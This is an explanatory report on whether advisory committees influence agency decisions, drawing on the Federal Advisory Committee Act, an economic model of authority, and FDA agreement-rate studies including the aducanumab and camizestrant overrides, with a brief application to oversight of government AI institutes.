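# Do purely advisory oversight bodies change what technical agencies decide?

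## What is an advisory body, and what counts as changing a decision?

An advisory body is a group, usually of outside experts, that gives a government agency recommendations the agency may lawfully reject. Governments tend to attach these groups to agencies whose work depends on technical judgment. In the United States, panels of physicians and other specialists advise the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new medicines. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, which the Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality Standards and Sound Science* (2008) describes as an independent committee of scientists, advises the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on air quality standards. Both agencies make the final decision, so it is not obvious why officials with a large staff of their own would do something they did not already want to do because a part-time committee suggested it.

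Perhaps advisory bodies never change what an agency decides, and the agency follows their advice when it suits and ignores it otherwise. Or the advice might influence decisions considerably despite having no legal force. These two possibilities can leave very similar records, which is why the subject is mostly so difficult to study.

### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Much of the evidence comes from the United States, where one statute governs most federal advisory bodies. Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972, after a House committee had found that these bodies were multiplying without any common policy to justify their cost. The Act's current text, in the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* (2024), covers any committee, board, panel or similar group that the President or an agency sets up or uses to get advice, unless all its members are federal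 employees. Committees that advise the Central Intelligence Agency or the Federal Reserve are exempt, as are those that the National Academy of Sciences creates. Under the Act, the function of advisory committees "should be advisory only", and only the President or a federal officer may decide what to do about their recommendations, unless another statute or a presidential directive provides otherwise.

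The rest of the Act is mostly about openness and control. Before meeting, a committee must file a charter that states its objectives and duties. Its members' points of view must be fairly balanced. It must meet in public unless the President or the agency head gives written reasons for closing a session, and it must keep detailed minutes and let the public inspect its papers. It expires after two years unless the government renews it or a statute sets another term. The agency controls procedure through a designated federal officer, who must call or approve each meeting and may adjourn it. The officer also approves the agenda, except for committees that advise the President.

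Committees do not always comply. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined 11 of them in *Federal Advisory Committees* (2020) and found that four had broken at least one of the rules it checked on renewing charters, keeping minutes and settling recommendations in open session. The 11 were not chosen as a representative sample. Courts do enforce the Act. In January 2026 a court ruled against the Department of Energy, whose secretary had hand-picked five researchers to review climate science outside the Act's procedures, according to Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*. The ruling concerned how the government had obtained advice and did not require any agency to follow it.

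The number of federal advisory committees is uncertain, but the best guess seems to be between 750 and 900. GAO counted nearly 960 in fiscal year 2019, at a cost of about $373 million. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, counted 1,021 in fiscal 2023, 58% of them required by statute. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice* reported that the Trump administration ended about 160 committees, or 15%, in fiscal 2025, which would leave roughly 900. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that opposes the cuts, counted more than 750 committees at 51 agencies in 2026. That April, the website of the General Services Administration, which administers the Act, still listed "approximately 1,000", which looks like a round figure that nobody has revised.

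### Five degrees of power

Legislators can give an advisory body more than the Act does, or less. Ranked roughly from weakest to strongest, the arrangements are these:

1. Advice alone: the body makes recommendations, and the agency may ignore them without publishing or answering them.
2. Publication right: the body may make its findings public without the agency's consent.
3. Duty to explain: an agency that departs from the advice must give its reasons, and a court can review them.
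4. Duty to reply: the agency must accept or reject each recommendation in writing by a deadline.
5. Binding advice: the agency must carry out the recommendation, or may not exceed a limit that the body has set.

A purely advisory body is one that can only give advice. The ranking is rough, because a court-enforced duty to explain may well constrain an agency more than an unenforced duty to reply, and a single statute can combine several of these powers.

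Committees under the 1972 Act do not fit neatly into this list. They are more than purely advisory, because the agency cannot take back what a committee has said at an open meeting, but they lack a full right to publish, because the agency can decline to call the meeting. The Act contains one duty to reply. Within a year of a public report from a committee that advises the President, the President must send Congress either proposals for action or reasons for inaction. Stuessy and Marchsteiner note that the Act gives other committees no such entitlement. If an American agency heeds its committees, that may be partly because the meetings are open rather than because of the advice.

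### Agreement and influence

Researchers who study advisory bodies usually begin by calculating the share of recommendations that the agency's later decisions matched. This share is the agreement rate (some studies call it concordance or alignment), and most people discuss the FDA's committees in terms of it. An agency decision that goes against a recommendation is an override.

An advisory body's influence is the difference between what the agency did and what it would have done without the advice. Suppose an agency decides 100 cases and agrees with its advisers in 90 of them, but would have reached the same answer in 80 without their advice. Assuming the advice never pushed the agency away from the advisers' answer, it changed only 10 decisions, half of the 20 in which the two would otherwise have disagreed. Now suppose a second agency agrees with its advisers in only 60 of 100 cases, but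 would have matched them in just 30 without their advice. Its agreement rate is much lower, but the advice changed 30 decisions, three times as many as at the first agency.

Anyone can observe the 90, but the 80 has to come from comparison or inference. Better record-keeping would not solve this. GAO found that eight of the nine committees it examined that make recommendations try to track what the agency does with them. Such tracking is useful, but even perfect records would show only whether the agency agreed with the advice.

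The phrase "without the advice" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the committee met and stayed silent on this case, or that the committee did not exist. Suppose an agency drops a weak proposal because it expects a rough hearing, and the committee then sees only the stronger version and endorses it. The committee's existence changed the proposal a good deal, even though its advice at the meeting changed nothing. The agreement rate can also overstate a committee's influence. Advisers who want agency officials to listen may trim their recommendations to what they think the officials will accept, which raises the rate without any change in the agency's decisions.

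### How advice without force can work

There are at least four routes by which a recommendation that an agency is free to ignore might still change what it does.

The most innocent way an advisory body can change a decision is by supplying new information. In Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026), Hilary Babcock, an infectious disease researcher who sat on a federal committee on hospital infections, said that government staff know the literature well enough but do not work in hospitals, so they may not see what a ward would have to do to follow a guideline. Carrie Wolinetz, who worked with advisory committees as an official at the National Institutes of Health, said in the same report that they raised practical problems she might not have thought of. Her testimony deserves somewhat more weight than Babcock's, because she received advice rather than gave it,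 and former members have a reason to think well of their own advice. The mathematician Juan Meza gives an example. His committee told the National Science Foundation that researchers were worried about thin support for mid-sized laboratories, and in 2016, according to Scientific American, the foundation created a funding programme for mid-scale projects. We don't know whether it would have done so without the committee's advice.

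The expectation of criticism can change a decision before the advisers have said anything. Staff who know that a panel will question them in public have reason to fix the weak parts of a proposal first, or to abandon it. This may be the most important of the four routes, and it is certainly the hardest to document, because the agency and the committee will agree almost every time whether the agency improved its proposals in anticipation or the committee had no effect at all.

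Overriding advice can also embarrass an agency publicly, since journalists may report it and the agency's opponents may quote the advisers. Meza recalled that a committee once advised the leaders of the Department of Energy against an investment in supercomputers, and that they followed the advice reluctantly. Their reluctance suggests that they would otherwise have gone ahead, which would make this influence in the strict sense. But this is one member's memory of events years ago, and it doesn't show whether the leaders feared embarrassment or found the argument hard to answer.

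Finally, people outside the agency may use the advice. A judge reviewing an agency's decision or a legislator preparing for a hearing can read what the agency's own experts told it. Kelly Holley-Bockelmann, who chaired NASA's astrophysics committee until the agency closed it, told Michigan Public that NASA sometimes did not listen, but that members still thought it important to get their view "down on record". Any agreement study would count such advice as overridden, even if it shaped a court ruling or a budget years later.

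Information can change a decision even when the advisory body shares it privately. The other three routes require an audience, or at least the prospect of one, which is why powers such as publication might matter.

### Formal and real authority

The economic model in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) fits the information route quite well. It separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the model, a principal has the right to choose among several projects, and an agent studies them and proposes one. All the projects look alike until somebody studies them, and at least one would be very bad, so a principal who has learned nothing will not pick one at random.

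The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the agent does so with probability *e*. An informed principal takes her own favourite, worth *B* to her, whatever the agent has proposed. An uninformed principal accepts the proposal of an informed agent, because on average it is worth *αB* to her, where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests coincide. Her expected payoff is therefore

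*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*)

where *g*(*E*) is the cost of her own inquiries. The middle term is the interesting one. With probability (1 − *E*)*e* the agent gets his way, although he has no right to decide anything.

An agency might defer to advisers it could overrule because it knows less than they do and wants roughly the same things. This explanation treats the agency as the principal and the advisory body as the agent, but only by analogy, since Aghion and Tirole had in mind hierarchies such as boards and managers. They find that a subordinate gains real authority when the superior is overloaded or the decision is urgent, so we would expect the same of advisers. We would also expect advisers to have less influence over an agency with a large scientific staff, which can usually find the information itself. Inside such an agency, the political head may be the one who lacks information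 and may depend on career officials for it. Brian Feinstein, who studies expert panels at the University of Pennsylvania, told Bloomberg Law that conservative presidents have used outside boards as a counterweight to career staff for this sort of reason.

The model also shows that agreement rates can be similar even when advisers' influence differs greatly. In a simple version, only two projects are worth considering, and *α* is the chance that both parties prefer the same one. The agency agrees with a proposal either because it has learned nothing itself (probability 1 − *E*) or because it has looked into the matter and wants the same project (probability *Eα*). In an invented example, *α* is 0.8. An agency that informs itself 90% of the time agrees with 10% + 72% = 82% of proposals, but the advice settles only 10% of its decisions. An agency that informs itself 20% of the time agrees with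 80% + 16% = 96%, and the advice settles 80%. A 14-point difference in agreement therefore accompanies a 70-point difference in the share of decisions settled by the advice.

### When does an override pay?

In this model an informed principal who disagrees simply overrules the agent, and nobody makes her pay for it. An agency may have to pay. A crude rule, which is only illustrative and which no study has estimated, is that the agency overrides its advisers when

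gain from overriding > chance that someone notices × penalty if they do

Suppose an agency gains 10 by overriding the advice and faces a penalty of 30 if the override is noticed. If the chance of being noticed is 0.2, the expected penalty is 6 and the agency overrides. If the chance is 0.8, the expected penalty is 24 and it complies. The quality of the advice and the agency's opinion of it are the same in both cases. The agency would switch from overriding to complying when the chance of being noticed passes one third.

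The stronger powers act on different parts of this rule. A publication right raises the chance that someone notices. A duty to explain also does this, and it can raise the penalty because a court may strike the decision down. A duty to reply makes it difficult for the agency to ignore a recommendation unnoticed. New information lowers the agency's estimate of what it would gain by overriding the advice. Under this rule, an agency that stands to gain 40 will override the advice even when everyone is watching, and only a larger penalty or binding advice would stop it.

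### AI institutes

An AI institute is a government body that tests and studies advanced AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It has to decide which models to test, which dangers to look for and how much of its findings to publish. Other agencies take outside advice on technical decisions like these. CAISI's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, already has advisory committees, and none had been closed when its spokesperson commented in early 2025, according to AIP, the American Institute of Physics. But much of an institute's work relies on confidential access to companies' models, so outsiders would often have no way of knowing that it had rejected good advice. In the terms of the rule above, the chance of being noticed starts low. Anyone designing oversight for an institute therefore needs to know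 whether overseers could change its decisions by advice alone or would need one of the stronger powers.

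## How often does the US drug regulator follow its advisory committees?

The FDA follows its advisory committees' recommendations at least 70% of the time, and probably closer to 85%. The agreement rate ranges from 72% to 88% in five counts published since 2006. The two largest counts seem to conflict on whether the FDA is stricter or more lenient than its advisers when it rejects their advice.

### From the agency's question to the vote

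A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States applies to the FDA, whose staff review the evidence. According to McKinsey's *FDA advisory committee outcomes*, reviewers who want outside help finish a first assessment, pick out the questions on which they need advice, and convene a committee to hear presentations, discuss the questions and vote. So the FDA chooses which applications a committee sees and which questions the committee considers.

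*Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers 88 drug meetings, in which a median of 15 members took part. About half were permanent members, who generally serve for several years. The rest were temporary members who joined for particular meetings because they knew the subject. Most members are medical or scientific experts, but some represent patients, consumers or industry.

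Before an advisory committee meets, the FDA releases briefing papers that can make its reviewers' opinion fairly plain. One example is deramiocel, a cell therapy developed by the company Capricor for the heart disease that accompanies Duchenne muscular dystrophy. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA panel rejects Duchenne therapy over efficacy concerns*, the reviewers concluded in the papers that the main trial had missed its primary goal, and they could not identify any group of patients who might benefit.

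At the meeting the company argues its case, and FDA scientists usually present their own reading of the data. Public Citizen's *Suboptimum Use of FDA Drug Advisory Committees* (2006), a letter to the *Lancet* from a consumer advocacy group, found that the FDA gave no scientific presentation at 49 of 275 drug meetings between 1997 and mid-2006, so the members heard only the company's. Many meetings also set aside time for the public to speak. Then the committee discusses the agency's questions and votes. The committee voted 9–3 against deramiocel, as Fidler reported in July in *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel* (2026).

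The committee's vote does not bind the FDA, whose reviewers then return to the application and weigh what they heard. In November 2026, the FDA rejected deramiocel for the second time, according to *Capricor Shares Sink 74% After FDA Rejects Duchenne Cell Therapy* (Griffith, 2026).

Advisory committees vote on different kinds of questions. One may vote on whether the evidence supports approval, another on whether approval should wait for trial results, and a third on safety and effectiveness separately. Anyone calculating how often the agency agrees with its committees has to classify each of these votes as for or against approval.

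### The record from 2010 to 2021

The fullest count for prescription drugs is in Daval, Teng and colleagues' *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (2023). They collected the minutes of 409 meetings that the FDA's human drug committees held from 2010 to 2021, and compared the votes with what the agency later did. If a committee discussed two drugs on the same day, they counted that as two meetings.

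Committees voted on whether to approve a new drug at 219 of these meetings, and on a new use for an existing drug at 59. Another 28 votes were about safety measures, such as a new warning on the label. Eight were about withdrawing a drug, or one of its uses, after accelerated approval, which lets the FDA approve a treatment for a serious disease on provisional evidence. Most of the other meetings ended without a vote on any regulatory action.

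Daval and colleagues started with 314 votes and excluded five ties, three cases they could not classify and eight votes superseded by a later vote on the same drug. The FDA's actions up to November 2022 matched 262 of the remaining 298 votes, or 88%. The rate was similar for new drugs (88%), new uses (89%) and safety measures (88%). It was 75% for withdrawals, but that is only six of eight votes. Agreement showed no trend over the years, although it dipped to 19 of 26 votes in 2014.

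The FDA's eventual decision on a new drug matched a positive committee vote more often than a negative one. The agency approved 142 of the 147 new drugs that received a positive vote (97%) and declined to approve 40 of the 60 that received a negative vote (67%). The median time to approval was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. At any given time after the meeting, a drug still waiting for approval was about nine times as likely to receive it if the committee had backed the drug.

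In 20 of the 36 disagreements, the FDA approved a new drug after a negative vote, and in five it never approved a new drug despite a positive one. One of those five drugs was volanesorsen, which a committee had supported by only 12 votes to 8. Six disagreements were over new uses, three of which the FDA approved. Three were over safety, and in each the FDA declined to take a step that the committee wanted. In the remaining two, the FDA asked for the withdrawal of uses of the cancer drug atezolizumab that a committee had voted to keep.

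Some of these were hardly disagreements. When a committee advised the FDA to delay a decision on a new use of the cancer drug pembrolizumab until more trial results arrived, the agency waited for the results and then approved it. In a tally this counts as approval after a negative vote, though the FDA did more or less what the committee had asked. Committees also advised delay for two other cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, but the FDA approved both before the trial results arrived.

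### Earlier and overlapping counts

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) covered 376 voting meetings on drugs and medical devices from 2008 to 2015. It found that the FDA disagreed with its committees in 22% of cases, nearly twice the share Daval and colleagues found. Zhang told Brennan, in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (2019), that reducing each meeting to a single question loses some of the discussion, such as the doubts members express about their own votes.

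Chaudhry and colleagues found that the FDA followed, within 12 months, 75 of 88 advisory committee recommendations from 2017 to 2021, or 85%. They counted three ties as disagreements, and excluding those raises the figure to 88%. The consulting firm 3D Communications, which prepares companies for advisory committee meetings, calculated 86% for 2017 to 2022, according to Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions*.

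The lowest agreement rate is also the oldest. Public Citizen found that the FDA acted inconsistently with 20 of 71 votes (28%) held between 2001 and 2004. Daval and colleagues cite this as a result for 1997 to 2006, but those dates come from another part of Public Citizen's letter.

| Count | Votes | Followed until | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Citizen | 71 on drugs, 2001–04 | 12 months after the vote | 72% |
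| Zhang and colleagues | 376 on drugs and devices, 2008–15 | 12 months after the vote | 78% |
| Daval and colleagues | 298 on drugs, 2010–21 | November 2022 | 88% |
| Chaudhry and colleagues | 88 on drugs, 2017–21 | 12 months after the vote | 85% |

The samples in this table are too different to show a steady improvement. Public Citizen's figure is based on only 71 votes, so it has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Zhang's count includes devices and treats a safety recommendation as a disagreement if the FDA didn't act on it within a year. That time limit may matter a good deal. Zhang told Brennan that 13 of the 27 safety votes ended in disagreement, and in 12 of the 13 the FDA had failed to take the recommended step within a year. Daval and colleagues, who gave the agency longer, found only 3 disagreements in 26. The two samples are not the same, but it looks as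 though the FDA often does add the warning eventually.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the FDA departed from its committees more often when the members were divided. This makes sense, because a split vote gives the agency less reason to doubt its own judgment and gives its critics less to quote. Public Citizen had found no such pattern, but 71 votes may have been too few to reveal it. In Zhang's data, media coverage, public speakers and members' conflicts of interest made no detectable difference. The result on media coverage counts slightly against the idea that agencies follow advice for fear of embarrassment, although newspapers may be more likely to cover difficult cases, where disagreement is more likely anyway.

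### Is the FDA stricter than its advisers?

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the FDA tends to be stricter than its advisory committees. In 62 of the 83 disagreements they found (75%), the agency made a more restrictive decision after a favourable recommendation, and in the other 21 it was more lenient than the committee. Daval and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, that disagreement most often meant approval after a negative vote. Both conclusions are right for their own data, and they seem to conflict for two reasons.

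Committees recommend in favour of a product much more often than against it, so the FDA has many more chances to reject a favourable recommendation than an unfavourable one. MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019) reports Zhang's finding that the FDA did not follow 23% of favourable recommendations and 19% of unfavourable ones. These percentages imply about 266 favourable recommendations and 110 unfavourable ones. If the FDA had rejected both kinds at the same rate, it would still have been stricter than its advisers in about 71% of disagreements, only slightly below the actual 75%.

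The other reason, and the more important one, is follow-up time. Zhang and colleagues stopped the clock a year after each vote, whereas Daval and colleagues' headline figures run to November 2022, which for the earliest votes is more than 12 years. Fortunately, Daval and colleagues also reported where the new drugs stood after one year:

| New drugs, 2010–21 | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
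|---|---|---|
| Positive vote, then approved | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Negative vote, then not approved | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Overall agreement | 185 of 215 (86%) | 182 of 207 (88%) |
| Disagreements with the FDA stricter | 22 of 30 (73%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |

After one year, the FDA was the stricter party in 73% of the disagreements over new drugs, nearly the same share that Zhang and colleagues found across all the meetings they studied. By November 2022, it was the stricter party in only 20%. The overall agreement rate changed by just two points over the same period, so it does not reflect this reversal.

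The FDA appears more lenient the longer researchers wait, because its rejections are often temporary while its approvals usually last. When the agency turns down a drug that its committee liked, the company can answer the objections and apply again. If it succeeds, a disagreement becomes an agreement. Brennan reported that of the 48 new products in Zhang's data that the FDA held back after a favourable recommendation, 29 later won approval. A company can also return with better evidence after the committee and the FDA have both rejected its drug, and if the FDA then approves it, an agreement becomes a disagreement.

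The totals in the two columns differ because Daval and colleagues dropped the eight superseded votes from the later count. Six of these were negative votes on drugs that a committee supported at a second meeting and the FDA then approved. Dropping them seems fair, since the agency consulted a committee again, but it somewhat raises the share of negative votes that the FDA appears to have followed in the later count. With those six included, the FDA would have declined to approve only 40 of 66 drugs after a negative vote, or 61%.

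The one-year figures are a better measure of whether the FDA follows advice. A committee votes on the evidence it has, and an approval two years later may rest on a trial that was unfinished when the committee met. It is unfair to call such an approval an override, although Daval and colleagues complain, with some justification, that the FDA seldom reconvened the committee to look at the new data. However, the one-year cut-off counts an approval in the thirteenth month after a positive vote as a disagreement. Comparing each vote with the FDA's next formal decision on the same application would be better still.

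On the one-year figures, the FDA departs from 15% of positive votes on new drugs and 12% of negative ones, so it is not noticeably stricter or more lenient than its advisers about new drugs. It does seem slower to act than they would like, whether to approve a product or to add a warning to one. Zhang and colleagues call this a conservative approach to uncertainty.

### Aducanumab

In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, for Alzheimer's disease. Ten of the 11 committee members had voted against it, and several resigned in protest, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021*. One of those who resigned was Aaron Kesselheim, a professor of medicine at Harvard who later co-wrote Daval and colleagues' study. His resignation gives him a stake in the argument over how the FDA should use its committees,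 though it could hardly have affected the study's count of public votes.

The committee had considered whether Biogen's trials showed that aducanumab worked. The FDA instead granted accelerated approval based on an argument the members had not voted on, that the drug cleared amyloid plaques from the brain and that this was reasonably likely to help patients.

The agency had overridden its advisers on prominent drugs before. In 2016 it approved eteplirsen, the first drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, over a committee's objections. In July 2019 it approved selinexor for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, after the committee had voted 8–5 to wait for results from a further trial. MedCity News reported that the board monitoring that trial had given the agency confidential early results, which the advisers had not seen. Joseph Ross, one of Zhang's co-authors, said at the time that if the evidence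 was too weak for the committee, it might also be too weak for the insurers who would have to pay for the drug.

In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, restricted its coverage of aducanumab to patients in clinical trials, and few people ever took the drug. Staff of two House committees investigated the approval and published a critical report that December. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it was giving the drug up. This does not prove that the advisory committee was right about the science, since a company may drop a product for commercial reasons. But the FDA's decision did not give most patients access to the drug, and several of the agency's advisers resigned over it.

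Jim DiBiasi, co-founder of 3D Communications, told Pink Sheet that the Biogen case was "sort of an outlier". He is probably right for a vote as lopsided as 10 out of 11. Approvals against advice get more publicity than refusals, as Brennan pointed out, so the cases people remember make the FDA look more lenient than the one-year figures do.

### Overrides in 2025 and 2026

The agreement rate may have fallen since then. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies found that the FDA went against three of seven committee votes in 2025 (43%), compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. The FDA approved two cancer drugs, UroGen's Zusduri and GSK's Blenrep, after negative votes, and rejected Seikagaku's SI-6603 after a positive one. The votes it followed included a 10–1 vote against extending the use of the antipsychotic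 Rexulti to post-traumatic stress disorder.

The FDA overrode its committees in three of seven votes, which is far too few votes to prove that the agency changed its behaviour. If its true override rate had stayed at 16%, and each decision were independent of the others, there would still be about a 9% chance of at least three overrides in seven votes. That chance is low enough to make the override rate worth watching.

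Committees did not consider another drug application until April 30, 2026, when the FDA's cancer advisers met to discuss two AstraZeneca products. They voted 7–1 for a new use of Truqap in prostate cancer and 6–3 against camizestrant, a breast cancer drug, as McKenzie, in *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*, reported. At least four products that went before committees between April and July of that year have since received a decision:

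| Product | Committee vote | FDA decision | Followed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truqap (prostate cancer) | 7–1 for, April | Approved, June | Yes |
| Camizestrant (breast cancer) | 6–3 against, April | Accelerated approval, September | No |
| Moderna's flu vaccine | Unanimous for, June | Approved, August | Yes |
| Deramiocel (Duchenne heart disease) | 9–3 against, July | Rejected, November | Yes |

RTTNews' *FDA Approves Truqap Combination For PTEN-Deficient Metastatic Prostate Cancer* reports the approval of Truqap. The FDA had declined to review Moderna's mRNA seasonal flu vaccine earlier in the year, according to Alvarado (2026) in *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*. ABC News' *FDA approves Moderna's mRNA seasonal flu vaccine* (2026) reports that the agency approved it less than two months after the panel's vote.

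Camizestrant is the only override of the four, and it resembles aducanumab in an important way. In AstraZeneca's trial, patients switched to camizestrant as soon as a blood test found a mutation that makes tumours resistant to treatment, without waiting for scans to show that the cancer was growing. The FDA asked the committee whether switching early had produced a clinically meaningful benefit. The six members who voted no objected to the trial's design, according to Reuters' *FDA panel rejects risk-benefit profile of AstraZeneca cancer drug* (2026), and McKenzie reports that the discussion kept returning to the lack of evidence that patients lived longer.

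When the FDA (2026) announced its accelerated approval in September, it acknowledged that nobody had yet confirmed whether switching early gives patients a meaningful benefit, and it required further studies. So the agency more or less accepted the committee's doubt but approved the drug anyway, based on how long patients had lived without their disease getting worse. Free Press Journal's *AstraZeneca's Breast Cancer Drug Etcamah Gets US FDA Approval* accurately describes this as approval despite the panel's rejection, but the agency and the panel seem to have disagreed less about the facts than about whether to let patients have the drug while the evidence was still coming in.

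One override in four votes is a rate of 25%, but an agency that overrides 16% of votes would override at least one in a set of four about half the time. In July, Fidler (2026) reported in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* that a committee had voted narrowly for wider use of four peptides, despite a lack of good evidence for them. Adding that vote would not help much, because the year's figure would become one in five or two in five, depending on what the FDA does about the peptides.

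Over the two years combined, the FDA overrode four of 11 committee votes, or 36%. The chance of at least that many overrides at the old rate is about 8%, so the 2026 decisions have barely altered the case that something has changed. Even if the rate has risen, the reason could be that the FDA now convenes committees mainly for its hardest cases. Three of the four overrides were approvals of cancer drugs that the advisers had voted against.

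## Does agreement show that the advice changed the decision?

A high agreement rate does not show that the advice changed the decision. Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for the FDA's record of agreeing with its advisers: the advisers may often convince the agency, they may accurately predict what it was going to do anyway, or the agency may organise the meeting to favour the decision it wants.

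All three would produce a high agreement rate. To tell them apart, we would need to know what the FDA's reviewers thought before the meeting. If the advisers convince the agency, some of its decisions should differ from the reviewers' earlier opinion in the direction of the vote. If the advisers only predict the decision, it should match the earlier opinion even when the committee votes the other way. Arranged meetings would be the hardest to detect, because the earlier opinion, the vote and the decision would all match. We would have to look for signs in the meeting itself, such as a slanted question, or check whether committees appointed by somebody else disagree with the agency more often, as they should if the agency arranges its own meetings.

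### Correcting for chance

Some agreement would occur even if votes and decisions had nothing to do with each other, because committees favour most new drugs and the FDA approves most of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for comparing two judges, corrects for this. Daval and colleagues did not calculate it, but their figures for new drugs up to November 2022 are enough to do so:

| | Approved | Not approved | Total |
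|---|---|---|---|
| Positive vote | 142 | 5 | 147 |
| Negative vote | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 162 | 45 | 207 |

The vote matched the decision for 142 + 40 = 182 of the 207 drugs, or 88%. Committees voted for 71% of the drugs and the FDA approved 78%. If the two were unrelated, both would say yes to 71% × 78% = 56% of drugs and no to 29% × 22% = 6%, so they would agree on about 62% by chance. Kappa is the agreement above chance, divided by the most that there could have been:

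κ = (0.879 − 0.619) / (1 − 0.619) = 0.68

The same calculation on the one-year figures gives a chance agreement of 55% and a kappa of 0.69. McKinsey published a similar table for 63 votes on new drugs from 2001 to 2010, and its kappa is 0.67. So the votes and decisions are clearly related, and the relationship is about equally strong in each count.

But kappa rules out only coincidence. It is usually used to check whether two people who judge separately, such as two radiologists reading the same scans, see the same thing. Their agreement isn't evidence that one persuaded the other. Suppose that 70% of new drugs deserve approval, and that the FDA and a committee each judge 93% of drugs correctly, without communicating and with unrelated mistakes. They would agree on 87% of the drugs, and kappa would be 0.70. These hypothetical results are very close to the real ones, even though neither body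 influenced the other.

### Good drugs win votes and approvals

The speed of approval might look like better evidence. Daval and colleagues found a ninefold advantage for drugs with a positive vote (hazard ratio 9.42, 95% confidence interval 6.0 to 14.8).

The strength of a drug's evidence affects both the vote and the approval. A drug that worked well in two large trials will probably persuade the committee, and would probably have persuaded the reviewers anyway. Daval and colleagues compared drugs by committee vote without adjusting for the quality of the trials. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 82 meetings of the FDA's cancer committee that linked approval to features such as randomisation and the use of more than one trial. If the votes had no effect, but strong applications were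 approved ten times as fast as weak ones and the committee could almost always tell them apart, the hazard ratio would still be about nine.

New evidence that emerged after the vote may also have influenced the FDA's decisions, since a quarter of the drugs it approved after a negative vote were approved more than four years later. The committee may have caused some of this delay, if the agency would otherwise have approved the drugs at once, but the hazard ratio does not measure how much.

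Genevieve Kanter, a health policy researcher, interpreted the approvals after negative votes as a sign that the FDA looks for reasons to approve drugs. She suggested that the agency is really asking its committees, "What is preventing this drug from being approved right now?" (Craven, 2023, *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says*). Her interpretation puts too much weight on the long follow-up, since the FDA departed from positive and negative votes about equally often in the first year. Still, if Kanter is right, a negative vote could matter a good deal without stopping a drug, because the company would learn what to fix.

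### An attempt to estimate influence

Forrest and colleagues looked for studies of what affects FDA approvals besides trial data, and found 15. Only one was designed to estimate the influence of committee votes rather than to document agreement. That study, Lavertu and Weimer's *Federal Advisory Committees, Policy Expertise, and the Approval of Drugs* (2011), used data on drugs and medical devices from 1997 to 2006. Lavertu and Weimer measured the share of members who voted for approval, rather than classing each committee's vote as for or against. They used regression models to estimate how this share affected the FDA's decision and, separately, how long the agency took to approve a product after the meeting.

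The models controlled for other factors. Forrest and colleagues list, among others, whether the drug was a new kind of molecule, whether it had priority status, how much attention interest groups and the media were paying, and which president was in office. A larger share of votes in favour still made approval more likely and shortened the wait. The party in power made no difference to how the agency treated the advice.

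McKinsey's figures show that approval also came faster when more members voted in favour. The median time to approval was 140 days when at least two thirds of the members had voted in favour, 191 days when between one and two thirds had, and 699 days when a third or fewer had. This graded relationship, which researchers often take as a sign of cause and effect, is a weak sign here because a drug with better evidence would presumably win both more votes and a quicker approval. None of the factors that Forrest and colleagues list for Lavertu and Weimer's models measures the strength of the trials or the reviewers' views before the meeting.

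Lavertu and Weimer also acknowledge that they could study the FDA's decision to consult a committee, and the delay this might cause, only for products that the agency later approved. They could not tell whether the FDA consulted differently on products it rejected. This matters because, as Forrest and colleagues point out, agreement may be "partly artifactual" if the FDA chooses which cases its advisers see. Lavertu and Weimer's results make influence more plausible, but we would also expect them if the committee and the agency were judging the same trials independently.

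### Does the agency want information or protection?

The FDA's reasons for seeking advice affect how we should interpret its agreement with that advice. The political scientist Susan Moffitt argued in *Promoting Agency Reputation Through Public Advice* (2010) that the agency uses committees to manage its reputation and avoid embarrassment, as well as to fill gaps in its own knowledge. An agency that wants to protect its reputation has a reason to follow a public vote even when it finds the argument unconvincing, but also to seek votes that it expects to like. Both raise the agreement rate, but only the first means that the advice influenced the decision.

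Doherty (2013), in *Seeking Experts*, puts more weight on knowledge, arguing that agencies turn to committees when they are sufficiently uncertain about policy. The two accounts are hard to choose between. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Benefits of Public Advisory Committees at the FDA*, Moffitt's later work on drugs from 1986 to 2009 found that the FDA was much more likely to consult a committee about "priority" drugs, which tend to be innovative and to have uncertain effects. The agency knows least about these drugs, but a mistake on them would also be the most embarrassing.

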